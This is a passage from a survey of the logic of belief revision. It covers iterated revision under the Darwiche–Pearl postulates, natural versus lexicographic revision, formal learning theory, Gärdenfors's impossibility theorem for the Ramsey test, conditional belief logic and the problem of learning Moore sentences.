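Ann's credences match the known chances and she updates them correctly, so she is not at fault for giving up her belief that heads will come within seven flips. Keeping the belief could lead her to expect heads from a fair coin merely because it has landed tails six times. If Preservation were a norm for every kind of rational belief, she would be at fault, so the case counts against Preservation even as a condition on perfect rationality.

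A defender of Preservation can say that Ann never believed that heads would come within seven flips and only thought it very likely. Levi would say this, since on his view full belief leaves no serious possibility of error. Preservation then holds because of what counts as a belief. Hansson's theorem supports this, because for beliefs that are all but certain, Preservation follows from how the agent updates her credences and is not an extra requirement. Such beliefs are important, since people treat many things as settled when they reason and plan. But Ann's belief that it will rain is of a different kind, and so are many of the beliefs people ordinarily attribute to one another.

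Preservation is therefore better understood as a distinguishing feature of one kind of belief than as a norm for all beliefs. Even for near-certain beliefs, the argument from credences assumes exact credences. Ann may not have these if she cannot say whether a mistake about Verdi is more likely than mistakes about both Bizet and Satie.

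## Repeated revision

When Ann updates her credences by Bayes' rule, she gets new credences that she can update again. An AGM revision gives her only a new belief set. To revise that set, she needs a new ranking of worlds, and the postulates place almost no conditions on it.

### Too weak and too strong

Suppose Ann sees a strange animal in the distance. It barks, so she believes that it is not a bird and cannot fly. If she learned that it was a bird, however, she would conclude that it flies. She ranks the possibilities as follows, from most to least plausible:

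1. It is not a bird and cannot fly.
2. It is not a bird but flies.
3. It is a bird and flies.
4. It is a bird and cannot fly.

Then the animal takes off. Ann now believes that it flies and is not a bird, so that world goes to the top of her new ranking. The eight postulates do not fix the order of the other three worlds, so she may rank the one where the animal is a flightless bird above the one where it is a flying bird. If she then learned that the animal was a bird, she would conclude that it cannot fly. She has lost her conditional belief that it flies if it is a bird, even though she learned only that it flies. She violates no postulate, since each of her revisions follows some ranking. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) concluded in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect conditional beliefs.

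The theory is also too strong if K∗p depends only on K and p, as many theorists assumed. Abe and Bob, who had the same beliefs about the steel subsidy, would then have to change them in the same way. The assumption also conflicts with the natural principle that if an agent learns something that contradicts what she learned just before, she should end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had learned only the later information.

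1. Zoe has no beliefs about the yard, and Tom believes only p ∨ q.
2. Both learn p. This is compatible with their beliefs, so both now have the belief set Cn({p}).
3. Both then learn ¬p. By the principle, they should end up as if they had learned only ¬p. Zoe then believes Cn({¬p}), and Tom believes Cn({¬p, q}).
4. So the same belief set and the same input lead to different results.

The first version of Darwiche and Pearl's theory, from 1994, had this conflict. In 1997 they avoided it by defining revision on belief states instead of belief sets.

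### Belief states

An agent's belief state consists of her belief set and whatever determines how she would change it. Tom and Zoe have the same belief set after step 2 but different belief states, because Tom still ranks a yard with only a dog above an empty one. Caie likewise holds that, on theories descended from AGM, a full description of an agent's beliefs includes her policy for revising them.

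Extensionality then has to change too. Darwiche and Pearl require only that agents in the same belief state who learn equivalent sentences end up with the same belief set. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, show that this requirement is too weak. An agent could respond to "there is a hen" and to "it is not the case that there is no hen" with the same beliefs but different rankings. If she then learned that there is no hen, she might conclude that there is a dog in one case and that there is no dog in the other. Booth and Meyer therefore require equivalent inputs to produce the same ranking.

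Darwiche and Pearl associate each belief state with a plausibility ordering of the kind Grove used. Two agents with the same ordering may be in different belief states, because they may have different policies for changing that ordering. Aravanis et al. (2019) show in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow more policies than a theory can capture if it identifies belief states with rankings.

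### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

K∗p∗q is an agent's belief set after she learns p and then q. Each revision acts on her whole belief state, so K∗p∗q can depend on more than the belief set K∗p. Darwiche and Pearl add four postulates, each corresponding to a condition on how the ranking changes when she learns p.

| Postulate | Plain reading | Condition on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C1: If q entails p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q. | Learning "it is a bird" makes no difference if she then learns "it is a swan". | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
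| C2: If q entails ¬p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q. | If the later information contradicts the earlier, only the later counts. | The ¬p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C3: If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ K∗p∗q. | If she would believe p on learning q, she still would after learning p. | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world remains so. |
| C4: If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ K∗p∗q. | If q would not lead her to reject p, it will not do so after she has learned p. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so. |

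To see why C1 has this effect, take any two p-worlds and let q be true in exactly those two. Since q entails p, by C1 learning p first does not change which of them she leaves open on learning q, so learning p cannot have changed their order. Conversely, if the p-worlds keep their order and q entails p, the best q-worlds stay the same, so C1 holds. Similar arguments work for the other three postulates.

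C3 rules out Ann's mistake about the animal. She would have believed that it flies on learning that it was a bird, so she must still believe this if she sees it fly first and then learns that it is a bird.

Credences give some independent support to these conditions. Hansson's modified Bayes' rule, which keeps a small share δ for the possibility that p is false, multiplies the probabilities of all p-worlds by one factor and those of all ¬p-worlds by another. The ratios within each group therefore stay the same, which agrees with C1 and C2. If the agent's credence in p rises, the p-worlds also gain on the ¬p-worlds, in line with C3 and C4. Hansson's rule is an instance of Jeffrey conditionalisation, a general method for updating on uncertain information that Delgrande et al. (2025) use to describe changes in a probabilistic belief state.

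### Natural and lexicographic revision

The four postulates leave open how far the p-worlds should rise. The two best-known answers lie at opposite extremes.

- Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed, moves only the best p-worlds to the top and leaves the order of all other worlds as it was.
- Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every p-world above every ¬p-world and keeps the order within each group.

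Suppose Ann sees another animal and at first finds all four combinations of bird and red equally plausible. She learns that it is a bird, then that it is red, and finally an expert tells her that it is not a bird. The table shows her rankings before the expert speaks, with 0 as the most plausible.

| World | Start | After "bird" (either method) | After "red" (natural) | After "red" (lexicographic) |
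|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird, not red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| red, not a bird | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When the expert rules out the first two worlds, natural revision leaves the last two tied, so Ann no longer believes that the animal is red. Lexicographic revision ranks the red non-bird world above the other, so she keeps the belief. She should keep it, because the expert said nothing about the colour.

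Natural revision loses the colour because Ann learned it while she believed that the animal was a bird, so only the possibility of a red bird moved up. In general, if q contradicts what she believes after learning p, natural revision gives K∗p∗q = K∗q, as if she had never learned p. According to Booth and Meyer, Darwiche and Pearl used this case against natural revision, although natural revision satisfies all four of their postulates.

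Booth and Meyer exclude natural revision by adding a postulate that Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed independently:

If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then p ∈ K∗p∗q.

This postulate combines the condition of C4 with the conclusion of C3, so it implies both when q is consistent. After revision by p, a p-world that was ranked level with a ¬p-world must become more plausible than it. Suppose Ann would not have rejected "red" on learning that the animal was not a bird. If she first learns that it is red and then that it is not a bird, she must still believe that it is red.

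Lexicographic revision passes this test but always favours the newer information, which can also give the wrong result. In another of Booth and Meyer's cases, Ann clearly sees a red creature in a wildlife park but cannot tell whether it is a bird. A local visitor tells her that, since it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer, and she sees that it is not a bird. She should conclude that the visitor was wrong. Under lexicographic revision, she instead keeps "if it is red, it is a bird", because it is newer than her observation of the colour, and concludes that the creature was not red.

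Booth and Meyer's alternative, restrained revision, moves the best p-worlds to the top, as natural revision does, and elsewhere uses p only to break ties. It keeps "red" in both stories. But it has trouble with a case from Darwiche and Pearl. A detective who believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder gets persuasive evidence against John, then equally persuasive evidence against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both did it, and lexicographic revision gives that result. Under restrained revision, the detective still believes there was only one murderer and concludes that John is innocent.

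The right answer seems to depend on which information deserves more trust. Ann's own view of the creature was better evidence than a stranger's rule, whereas the detective may have assumed a single murderer on very little evidence. A ranking of worlds and a sequence of sentences do not show how much trust each piece of information deserves. Booth and Meyer suggest enriching belief states so that they determine which method suits the context.

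### Learning two things in one sentence

C2 is the most disputed of the four postulates. Suppose Ann starts again with all four worlds tied, but this time she learns "it is a red bird" in a single sentence. Then she learns that it is not a bird. "Not a bird" entails "not a red bird", so C2 requires her to end up as if she had never heard the first sentence, with no view on the colour. Lexicographic revision satisfies C2, so it loses "red" here, although it kept "red" when the same information came in two sentences.

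Stalnaker's coin case, which Lin retells, has the same structure but specifies the sources. Alice reports that a coin in room 1 landed heads, and Bert reports the same of a coin in room 2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report at the same moment that the coins landed tails, Carla for room 1 and Dora for room 2. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, says that the coin in room 1 landed heads. His report contradicts the conjunction of what Carla and Dora said, so C2 requires the listener to ignore both of them. She must then go back to believing Bert about room 2, although Dora is more reliable than Bert and nobody has since contradicted her.

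A defender of C2 can reply that the listener learned only that Carla and Dora *said* these things. Elmer's report does not contradict that, so C2 does not apply. As in the composers example, the drawback of this reply is that inputs of this kind hardly ever conflict, so C2 would hardly ever apply.

Another reply is that the agent should treat simultaneous reports as a set of sentences rather than as one conjunction. If one member of the set turns out to be false, she keeps the others. She therefore ranks worlds in which one of the reports is true above those in which neither is, and she continues to believe "red". This gives the right results, but it requires denying that learning two things at once is the same as learning their conjunction.

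Probability explains why both ways of handling the case can seem right. Let the four worlds have a probability of 1/4 each.

- One source says "red bird", and Ann raises her credence in this to 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the other worlds. When she learns that it is not a bird, her credence in "red" becomes 0.01/0.02, or 1/2.
- Two independent sources, each 90% reliable, say "bird" and "red". The red bird now has probability 0.81, the non-red bird and the red non-bird have 0.09 each, and the remaining world has 0.01. When she learns that it is not a bird, her credence in "red" is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9.

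C2 therefore suits information that should be accepted or rejected as a whole. If a single witness was wrong about the bird, Ann has some reason to doubt his report of its colour. C2 does not suit independent reports that merely arrive together, so it cannot be a requirement on every revision by a conjunction. Chopra and colleagues connect the intuitions behind C2 with Recovery, which also gave doubtful results when applied without regard to where a belief had come from.

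### Which belief states can an agent reach?

Paolo Liberatore argues in *Iterated belief revision: from postulates to abilities* (2025) that this debate has concentrated too much on postulates. Postulates constrain particular revisions but leave open which belief states an agent can reach through any sequence of inputs. Liberatore therefore thinks one should also ask what a revision method can do.

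Revision sometimes needs to make two worlds equally plausible, but lexicographic revision cannot do this if one starts out more plausible than the other. Suppose someone thinks she is more likely to see a lunar eclipse in her lifetime than a solar one. Then a new job takes her to cities where she will be able to see both, and the difference should disappear. Lexicographic revision by p keeps the order of two worlds if p is true in both or false in both. If p is true in only one, that world becomes strictly more plausible. Natural revision cannot create ties either.

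Liberatore calls a revision method learnable if, for every ranking of worlds, some sequence of inputs leads to it from complete ignorance, where all worlds are tied. Lexicographic revision is learnable, but it cannot make an agent dogmatic, that is, bring her to a state in which all the worlds she rules out are equally implausible, unless those worlds were already tied. Full meet revision can make an agent dogmatic because it moves the best p-worlds to the top and ties all the rest. It turns any agent into something like the forgetful agent. Unlike lexicographic revision, however, it cannot reverse a whole ranking.

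No revision can lead back to complete ignorance, because the agent always believes what she has just learned, and that is a substantive belief unless it is a tautology. Liberatore calls a method plastic if it can reach every ranking except complete ignorance from any starting point. Severe revision is plastic because it moves the best p-worlds to the top and erases the differences among the worlds that they overtake. Those worlds are all ¬p-worlds, so severe revision violates C2. Lexicographic revision satisfies all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates but is not plastic.

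Liberatore does not claim that every ability is always desirable. Nobody should come to believe that Alessio is older than Ascanio if Belarus is larger than Belgium, and younger if it is not. But for a geologist who starts out knowing nothing about an area's minerals, every combination may be possible, and a method that cannot reach some of them is defective. An ability guarantees only that some sequence of inputs leads to a state, not that the agent will receive those inputs or that the state will be accurate.

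### Does revision lead to the truth?

Formal learning theory studies whether an inquirer's beliefs become true as she receives more information. She begins with a question that divides the possible worlds into answers. A strategy for forming beliefs lets her learn the true answer if, in every world that the question allows, she eventually believes the true answer and from then on keeps believing it, with consistent beliefs. She need not know when she has reached that point.

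Lin applies this test to the question of whether all ravens are black. The inductive strategy of generalising after seeing a hundred black ravens passes the test, and the sceptic's strategy fails.

A third strategy is counter-inductive. The inquirer initially believes that there is a non-black raven among the first hundred. If she sees none, she switches to believing that all ravens are black. This strategy also learns the true answer. But if the first non-black raven is the 101st, she starts with the true belief that not all ravens are black, gives it up after the hundredth black raven, and regains it one raven later. Lin calls a strategy stable if it never gives up the true answer once it has reached it.

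All three strategies can come from AGM plausibility orderings.

| Strategy | Ranking, from most to least plausible | Learns the answer if all ravens are black? | Learns it if some are not? | Always stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | No non-black raven, or the first is among the first 100; then the rest | yes | yes | yes |
| Counter-inductive | First non-black raven is among the first 100; then no non-black raven; then the rest | yes | yes | no |
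| Sceptical | All worlds tied | no | yes | yes |

Lin gives three arguments for rejecting the sceptical and counter-inductive strategies. First, the inductive strategy does at least as well as either of them in every possible world and better in some. Second, its worst result is better than theirs. Third, if some strategy can stably learn the answer to a question, an acceptable strategy must do so too. The third argument needs no general rule for choosing under uncertainty, but someone who values avoiding error above finding the truth could still prefer the sceptical strategy.

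An inquirer passes the test whether she generalises after five black ravens or waits for a million, so the test gives little guidance on what she should believe today. One could add criteria such as how quickly a strategy finds the answer or how often it leads her to change her mind.

### Inductive amnesia

The ravens example assumes that the inquirer remembers her observations. Some methods of repeated revision do not guarantee this, even when everything she learns is true. Suppose Ann will see two ravens. She expects all ravens to be the same colour and thinks black more likely than white. The table shows how her ranking changes when she sees that the first raven is white.

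| First raven, second raven | Start | After "the first is white" (natural) | After "the first is white" (lexicographic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| white, white | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| white, black | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| black, white | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On either method she now predicts that the second raven will be white, but she sees that it is black. With lexicographic revision she correctly believes that the first was white and the second black. With natural revision the best remaining world is the one in which both are black, so she concludes that the first raven was black too, although she saw that it was white. Restrained revision gives the same wrong result, because the first observation again did not move the true world above the one in which both are black.

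Ann could have avoided this by ranking all four worlds equally at the start. Natural revision would then have preserved both observations, but after the first raven she would have had no opinion about the second. Kevin Kelly studied this problem in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia* (1999). He found that some methods designed to change the agent's belief state as little as possible suffer from what he called inductive amnesia, meaning that they can predict future observations only if they forget past ones.

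Lexicographic revision does not lose earlier inputs in this way as long as the inputs are jointly consistent. Each input moves the worlds where it is true above the others, and later inputs cannot reverse this for a world where all the inputs are true. Those worlds end up at the top in their original order, so the agent has the same beliefs as if she had learned the conjunction of the inputs all at once. An inquirer with the inductive ranking can therefore learn whether all ravens are black by lexicographic revision.

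This is an argument for lexicographic revision when the inputs are reliable observations. It does not apply to Ann in the wildlife park, whose second most recent input was a stranger's false rule. Giving that rule priority over what she had seen led her to a false belief about the colour.

Natural revision fails with the ravens even though it is coherent by the standard of the eight AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's four. Those postulates relate an agent's beliefs to one another and to her inputs, whereas learning theory relates her whole strategy to the world. A strategy can also be reliable without being coherent in the AGM sense. Suppose an inquirer has no view on unobserved ravens until she has seen a hundred black ones, and then concludes that all ravens are black. This conclusion does not follow from her previous beliefs and the hundredth observation, so she violates Inclusion,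 yet she still learns the true answer. An AGM agent can reach the same conclusion only if she believes from the start that if the first hundred are black, all are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, operations that violate the AGM postulates have usually been prominent in learning theory.

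## Revision with conditionals and beliefs about one's own beliefs

KD45 models an agent's beliefs about her own beliefs but cannot express how her beliefs change. AGM models belief change, but only for beliefs about facts outside the agent's own mind. Logicians have been trying to combine the two theories since the 1980s. Problems arise as soon as the belief set K contains sentences whose acceptance depends on the agent's own state, as conditionals seem to.

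### The Ramsey test

The arrow → is a poor translation of "if". Zoe believes that there is a hen (p), and p entails ¬p → q for every q. Her belief set therefore contains "there is no hen → the moon is made of cheese", but she does not believe that if there is no hen, the moon is made of cheese.

Frank Ramsey suggested a better account in a footnote written in 1929. Two people who are arguing about "if p, will q?" and are in doubt about p, he wrote, add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Robert Stalnaker and others developed the idea, and AGM revision extends it to people who believe that p is false. Write p ⇒ q for "if p, then q". The Ramsey test is then:

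(p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K∗p.

The test gives a condition for accepting a conditional but leaves open what would make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces this approach to a 1978 paper by Gärdenfors and contrasts it with Ernest Adams's theory, which explains acceptance through conditional probability.

If conditionals that pass the Ramsey test belong to K, the AGM postulates for contraction need changing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest believes that the man in the next room is totally deaf. If she gives up this belief, she will accept "if I practise the trumpet in the middle of the night, I will keep him awake". She thus gains a belief by giving one up, which violates Inclusion.

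For revision, the test implies monotonicity: if K ⊆ K′, then K∗p ⊆ K′∗p. Suppose that K ⊆ K′ and q ∈ K∗p.

1. (p ⇒ q) ∈ K, by the test.
2. (p ⇒ q) ∈ K′, because K ⊆ K′.
3. q ∈ K′∗p, by the test.

So someone who starts with more beliefs never ends up with fewer after learning the same thing. This is suspicious, because a person with more beliefs has more that the new information can contradict.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

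In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a few plausible postulates for revision, including Preservation. To see the idea of the proof, suppose Zoe believes only that there is a hen in the yard (p), Tom believes only that there is a dog in the yard (q), and Ann believes everything that either of them believes. All three learn that the hen and the dog are not both there (n).

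1. n is compatible with Zoe's beliefs, so by Preservation she still believes p.
2. n is compatible with Tom's beliefs, so by Preservation he still believes q.
3. Ann's belief set contains both of theirs, so by monotonicity she believes p and q after learning n.
4. By Success she also believes n. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, although n is consistent, and this violates Consistency.

The theorem needs a condition to ensure that people like these three can exist, because monotonicity would be harmless if, for instance, everyone had the same beliefs. The condition looks weak, but Ann cannot consistently believe everything that Zoe and Tom do. By the test, Zoe believes "if they are not both there, there is a hen", and Tom believes "if they are not both there, there is a dog". Nobody can consistently accept both conditionals. An ordinary person who believes that both animals are there shares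 Zoe's and Tom's factual beliefs but not all their conditional ones.

The postulates nevertheless lead to a case like Ann's. If someone with no view on either animal learns p and then q, Vacuity requires her to expand twice and lose nothing, so she keeps the conditional she accepted when she believed only p. Had she learned q first, she would have accepted and kept Tom's conditional. The two expansions give the same belief set in either order, so that set contains both conditionals.

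The clash can arise without conditionals. Suppose Zoe's beliefs satisfy KD45, K now includes her beliefs about her own beliefs, and she has no view on the dog.

1. She does not believe q, so by axiom 5 she believes that she does not: ¬Bq ∈ K.
2. She learns q. This is compatible with her beliefs, so by Preservation ¬Bq ∈ K∗q.
3. By Success, q ∈ K∗q.
4. So she believes "there is a dog, and I do not believe that there is", a Moore sentence, which no KD45 agent can believe.

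She should give up ¬Bq, since it was true only until she learned about the dog. Preservation is meant to prevent losing information for no reason, so it makes no sense to apply it to a belief that the learning itself has made false.

### Ways out

One response is to reject the Ramsey test, as Rott did in 1986. This requires another account of conditionals, perhaps using the truth conditions that Lewis gave for counterfactuals. Another response is to weaken Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1992), in *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test*, investigate weakening either Preservation or the test while keeping the other. They also treat revision as a relation instead of a function, so that one belief state and one input may have several acceptable results.

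Levi accepts the test but denies that the conditionals which pass it belong in K. Line 2 of the monotonicity proof then fails, because conditionals that pass the test for one belief set may fail it for a larger one. This leaves the AGM postulates unchanged, since K again contains only factual sentences. But it also means that a conditional cannot be an ordinary belief or an ordinary input. When a visitor told Ann that the creature in the wildlife park was a bird if it was red, she seemed to learn a conditional, so Levi needs another account of what she learned.

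Leitgeb classifies the possible ways to avoid Gärdenfors's impossibility result and develops one that is close in spirit to Levi's. On this view, conditionals do not describe anything and have only the inferential role that the Ramsey test gives them. Both the test and Preservation hold in his models, which rank worlds. He concludes that Gärdenfors was wrong to present the two as alternatives.

Bonanno shows in detail how one can define revision by conditionals without running into the theorem. His models contain the agent's open worlds and a function that picks out, for each open world and each p, the p-worlds closest to it. The conditional p ⇒ q is true in a world if q is true in all the p-worlds closest to it. Revision is then belief in a conditional:

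q ∈ K∗p if and only if B(p ⇒ q).

One of Bonanno's conditions on closeness is that if any p-world is open for the agent, the p-worlds closest to each of her open worlds are also open. This yields Preservation. If q is in K, it is true in every open world and therefore in all those closest p-worlds, so she believes p ⇒ q. The agent believes conditionals, but the theorem does not apply because K contains only factual sentences. Bonanno also allows conditionals only between factual sentences, so no conditional can contain another.

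The condition makes closeness depend on what the agent believes, as in the earlier example of the book and the magazine on the table. So the conditionals that define revision are not claims about the table alone, which partly supports Levi and Leitgeb.

Judging by Zoe's case, it also seems right that conditional beliefs should be easier to lose than factual ones. If she learns that there is a dog too, she no longer has a reason to think that the hen is the one to keep. A theorist who restricts Preservation to factual sentences and one who follows Levi agree about every factual belief and differ mainly over whether to count conditionals as beliefs. Still, the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that theorists do not generally accept any existing AGM-style operations as adequate for conditional or modal sentences.

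### Conditional belief

One can also start from KD45 and add a second kind of belief, instead of adding conditionals to K. B(q | p) means that the agent believes q conditional on p. Its truth clause uses a plausibility model, which has a set of possible worlds, a list of the atomic sentences true in each world, and, for each world, a ranking of all the worlds by plausibility. Ties are allowed, and every non-empty set of worlds must have at least one most plausible member.

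B(q | p) is true at w if and only if q is true in all the p-worlds that are most plausible according to the ranking at w.

Plain belief is belief conditional on a tautology, written ⊤, so Bq is short for B(q | ⊤). Bq is true in w when q is true in all the worlds ranked top at w.

This is Grove's construction with two additions, as Caie points out. B(q | p) is a sentence, so it can occur inside other sentences, and the ranking can vary from world to world, so the agent can be uncertain about her own conditional beliefs. A world v is open from w when v is top-ranked at w. Some world is always top-ranked, so this relation is serial, and plain belief satisfies D as well as distribution and necessitation. Axioms 4 and 5 also hold if, for every world w, the worlds top-ranked at w have the same ranking as w.

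- Transitive: if v is open from w and u is open from v, then u is top-ranked at v. The ranking at v is the ranking at w, so u is open from w.
- Euclidean: if v and u are both open from w, then u is top-ranked at w. The ranking at v is the same, so u is open from v.

Plain belief therefore obeys KD45, which needs only the set of top-ranked worlds to be the same. The full condition adds introspection for conditional belief, so that Ann is right about whether she believes q conditional on p. Suppose she leaves open two worlds that both contain a white European swan. In one, she would respond to learning that the bird is black by giving up the belief that it is European, and in the other by giving up the law that European swans are white. If both worlds are top-ranked at each, she knows everything she believes but not how she would change her mind. This seems common, and KD45 allows it.

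Caie also shows that negative introspection for conditional belief does not require identical rankings. It holds if the ranking at w puts one world strictly above another whenever the ranking at any of w's top-ranked worlds does.

### The AGM postulates as laws of conditional belief

The simplest models have a single ranking for all worlds. Oliver Board axiomatised the logic of conditional belief for several agents, and *Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) gives an equivalent system for one agent. Most of this system's laws correspond to AGM postulates if we read B(q | p) as q ∈ K∗p and ⊥ as a contradiction.

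- Closure: beliefs conditional on p obey distribution and necessitation, just as plain beliefs do.
- Success: B(p | p).
- Superexpansion: B(r | p ∧ q) → B(q → r | p). The match is exact because r is in (K∗p)+q just when q → r is in K∗p.
- Subexpansion: ¬B(¬q | p) → (B(r | p) → B(r | p ∧ q)). This is the principle called Rational Monotonicity.
- Extensionality: provably equivalent conditions give the same beliefs.
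- Consistency: B(⊥ | p) → ¬p. This is weaker than the AGM postulate, because a model may simply contain no world in which a certain consistent sentence is true.

If p is a tautology, the third and fourth laws become Inclusion and Vacuity. Two further laws have no AGM counterpart, because they concern beliefs about beliefs:

B(r | p) → B(B(r | p) | q)

¬B(r | p) → B(¬B(r | p) | q)

When p and q are tautologies, these are axioms 4 and 5, and the law for Consistency becomes D. So KD45 is the part of the theory that covers unconditional belief.

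An agent can also believe a sentence so firmly that she would reach a contradiction if she revised by its negation. Baltag and colleagues follow earlier work in reading B(⊥ | ¬p) as "she knows p", and knowledge in this sense obeys S5. They then replace the belief operator with terms that record the reasoning behind each conditional belief, information that a belief set leaves out.

The last two laws imply that, conditional on q, Ann believes that she has all the conditional beliefs she has now, although learning q might change some of them. This makes sense if B(r | q) describes what she would come to believe about how things stood before she learned q. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, reads AGM in the same way: K∗p includes p and its consequences but not "someone informed me that p", which the learning itself made true. Describing Ann's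 beliefs about her new situation requires an operator that changes the situation.

### Operators for learning

In the 1990s Krister Segerberg introduced dynamic doxastic logic, which adds operators for belief change to Hintikka's logic of belief. [∗p]q means that q holds after the agent revises by p, and [+p]q and [÷p]q do the same for expansion and contraction. Segerberg complained that "AGM is not really logic; it is a theory about theories". In AGM, the theorist uses p ∈ K to describe the agent's beliefs, whereas Bp is a sentence that the agent herself can believe or doubt. The success postulate becomes the sentence [∗p]Bp, and one can ask whether it is always true. Dynamic epistemic logic, a closely related tradition, has mostly studied groups and public announcements.

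To evaluate [∗p]q in a world, one revises the ranking by p and then checks whether q is true in the same world. Caie's version uses natural revision, which moves only the best p-worlds to the top, and it revises the ranking at every world of the model. Johan van Benthem showed in 2007 that a few reduction axioms, added to the logic of conditional belief, yield every valid sentence with these operators. Three of them are simple:

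- [∗p]a ↔ a, if a is atomic. Learning about the yard does not change what is in it.
- [∗p]¬q ↔ ¬[∗p]q.
- [∗p](q ∧ r) ↔ ([∗p]q ∧ [∗p]r).

The axiom for belief has two cases. Write q′ for [∗p]q and r′ for [∗p]r.

- If ¬B(¬q′ | p), then [∗p]B(r | q) ↔ B(r′ | p ∧ q′).
- If B(¬q′ | p), then [∗p]B(r | q) ↔ B(r′ | q′).

In the first case, q′ is true in some of the best p-worlds. Revision has moved these to the top, so they are now the best worlds for anyone who then learns q. In the second case, none of the worlds that moved up matters, so the old ranking still determines which worlds are best.

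Each axiom pushes the operator past one connective or belief operator until it reaches atomic sentences, where it disappears. For example, suppose that p and q are factual and p is true in some world. To find out whether she believes q after learning p, put a tautology for the condition in the first case:

[∗p]Bq ↔ B(q | p).

This is the Ramsey test again, now as a theorem. It causes no trouble because the right-hand side describes her state before learning p, and she need not keep that description afterwards. For an example with a condition, let p be "it is a bird" and r be "it is red". The sentence [∗p]B(r | ¬p) says that after learning "bird", she would believe "red" if she then learned "not a bird". None of the best bird-worlds is a non-bird world, so the second case applies and the sentence reduces to B(r | ¬p). Learning "bird" first makes no difference, as the postulate C2 requires.

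The operators therefore add no expressive power, though sentences without them can become extremely long. Other methods of revision need a different axiom for belief. For lexicographic revision, which moves every p-world above every ¬p-world, only the test between the two cases needs to change. The first case now applies whenever p and q′ are both true in some world, even if it is not one of the best p-worlds.

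Some operators do not even satisfy Success for factual sentences. Camargo studies models that give each world a number, with 0 the most plausible, and measures how firmly the agent believes a sentence by how far up the numbers it stays true. Since the assignment of numbers is the same at every world, the agent has full introspection about every degree of conviction. One operator from the earlier literature adds 1 to the number of every world in which the input is false. If Zoe's most plausible world with a hen has the number 3, she must hear four times that there is a hen before she believes it, because after three reports that world is only as plausible as the best world without a hen. This may be a fair model of a stubborn person or a poor witness, but Camargo concludes that this operator and four similar ones do not capture the intuitions behind AGM. She instead proposes an operator that,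 for an input p, raises the numbers of the ¬p-worlds until they are all less plausible than the p-worlds.

Revising the ranking at every world assumes that when Zoe learns an atomic p, she comes to believe not only p but also that she believes p, that she believes that she believes it, and so on. If we instead revised the ranking only at the actual world, Zoe could learn that there is a hen and still think that she has no view on whether there is one, so she would no longer satisfy KD45.

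### Learning a Moore sentence

A rational agent cannot believe "there is a hen in my yard, but I don't believe there is", yet someone else can truthfully tell her this. Suppose Zoe has no view on whether there is a hen in her yard. She leaves open two worlds, one with a hen and one without, and ranks them as equally plausible. Tom, whom she trusts, correctly tells her, "There is a hen in your yard, and you don't believe it." If p is "there is a hen in Zoe's yard" and B means "Zoe believes that", then Tom's statement, m, is p ∧ ¬Bp.

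| Sentence | Hen, before the call | No hen, before the call | Hen, after the call | No hen, after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | true | false |
| Bp | false | false | true | true |
| p ∧ ¬Bp | true | false | false | false |

1. Before the call, she does not believe p in either world. So m is true in the world with the hen and false in the other.
2. When she learns m, the world with the hen moves to the top, and it is now the only one she leaves open.
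3. She now believes p, so ¬Bp is false in both worlds, and therefore so is m.
4. Since m is false in the world she leaves open, she does not believe it. Success fails: [∗m]Bm is false.

Tom told her the truth, but because she believed him, what he said is no longer true. Caie calls such sentences self-refuting. The result does not depend on natural revision, since Caie obtains it by deleting the worlds in which m is false. It also follows from the reduction axioms. [∗m]Bp reduces to B(p | m), which is true because m entails p, so [∗m]m reduces to p ∧ ¬B(p | m), which is false in every world. According to Caie, Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard proved in 2010 that, for introspective agents, all self-refuting sentences are in a certain sense Moorean.

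The simplest repair is to restrict Success to factual sentences, the only kind that the original AGM languages contain. A factual sentence that is true when Zoe learns it stays true, and [∗p]Bp then holds. Success can also be kept for some sentences with belief operators, since not all of them refute themselves. The models still give a sensible result for m, which is that Zoe should believe that there is a hen and that she believes it. The repair gives up only the general rule that one believes whatever one has just learned.

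The second repair keeps the rule but changes what Zoe learns. Tom's remark at noon expresses the proposition that at noon there is a hen in the yard and Zoe does not believe it. At 12:01 this proposition is still true, and Zoe can consistently believe that there was a hen in the yard at noon and that she did not believe it then. Caie concludes that if we want to keep Success in full, the objects of belief should be propositions of this kind, whose truth value does not change over time. Dating the propositions also removes the conflict between Preservation and axiom 5. When Zoe learns of the dog, she can keep the belief that at noon she had no view on it.

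The law B(m | m) works in this way. Conditional on m, the best world is the one with the hen, and m was true there before she learned it. So conditional belief satisfies Success even for Moore sentences, and only the dynamic operator, which evaluates m after she has learned it, does not.

Dating beliefs has its own drawback. Beliefs about the present, such as that it is now noon, also go out of date, and if they are genuine objects of revision, the difficulty returns for them. Restricting Success is less ambitious, but it assumes less about what belief is and suffices for any theory whose inputs are ordinary facts, such as facts about hens.

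### Several agents

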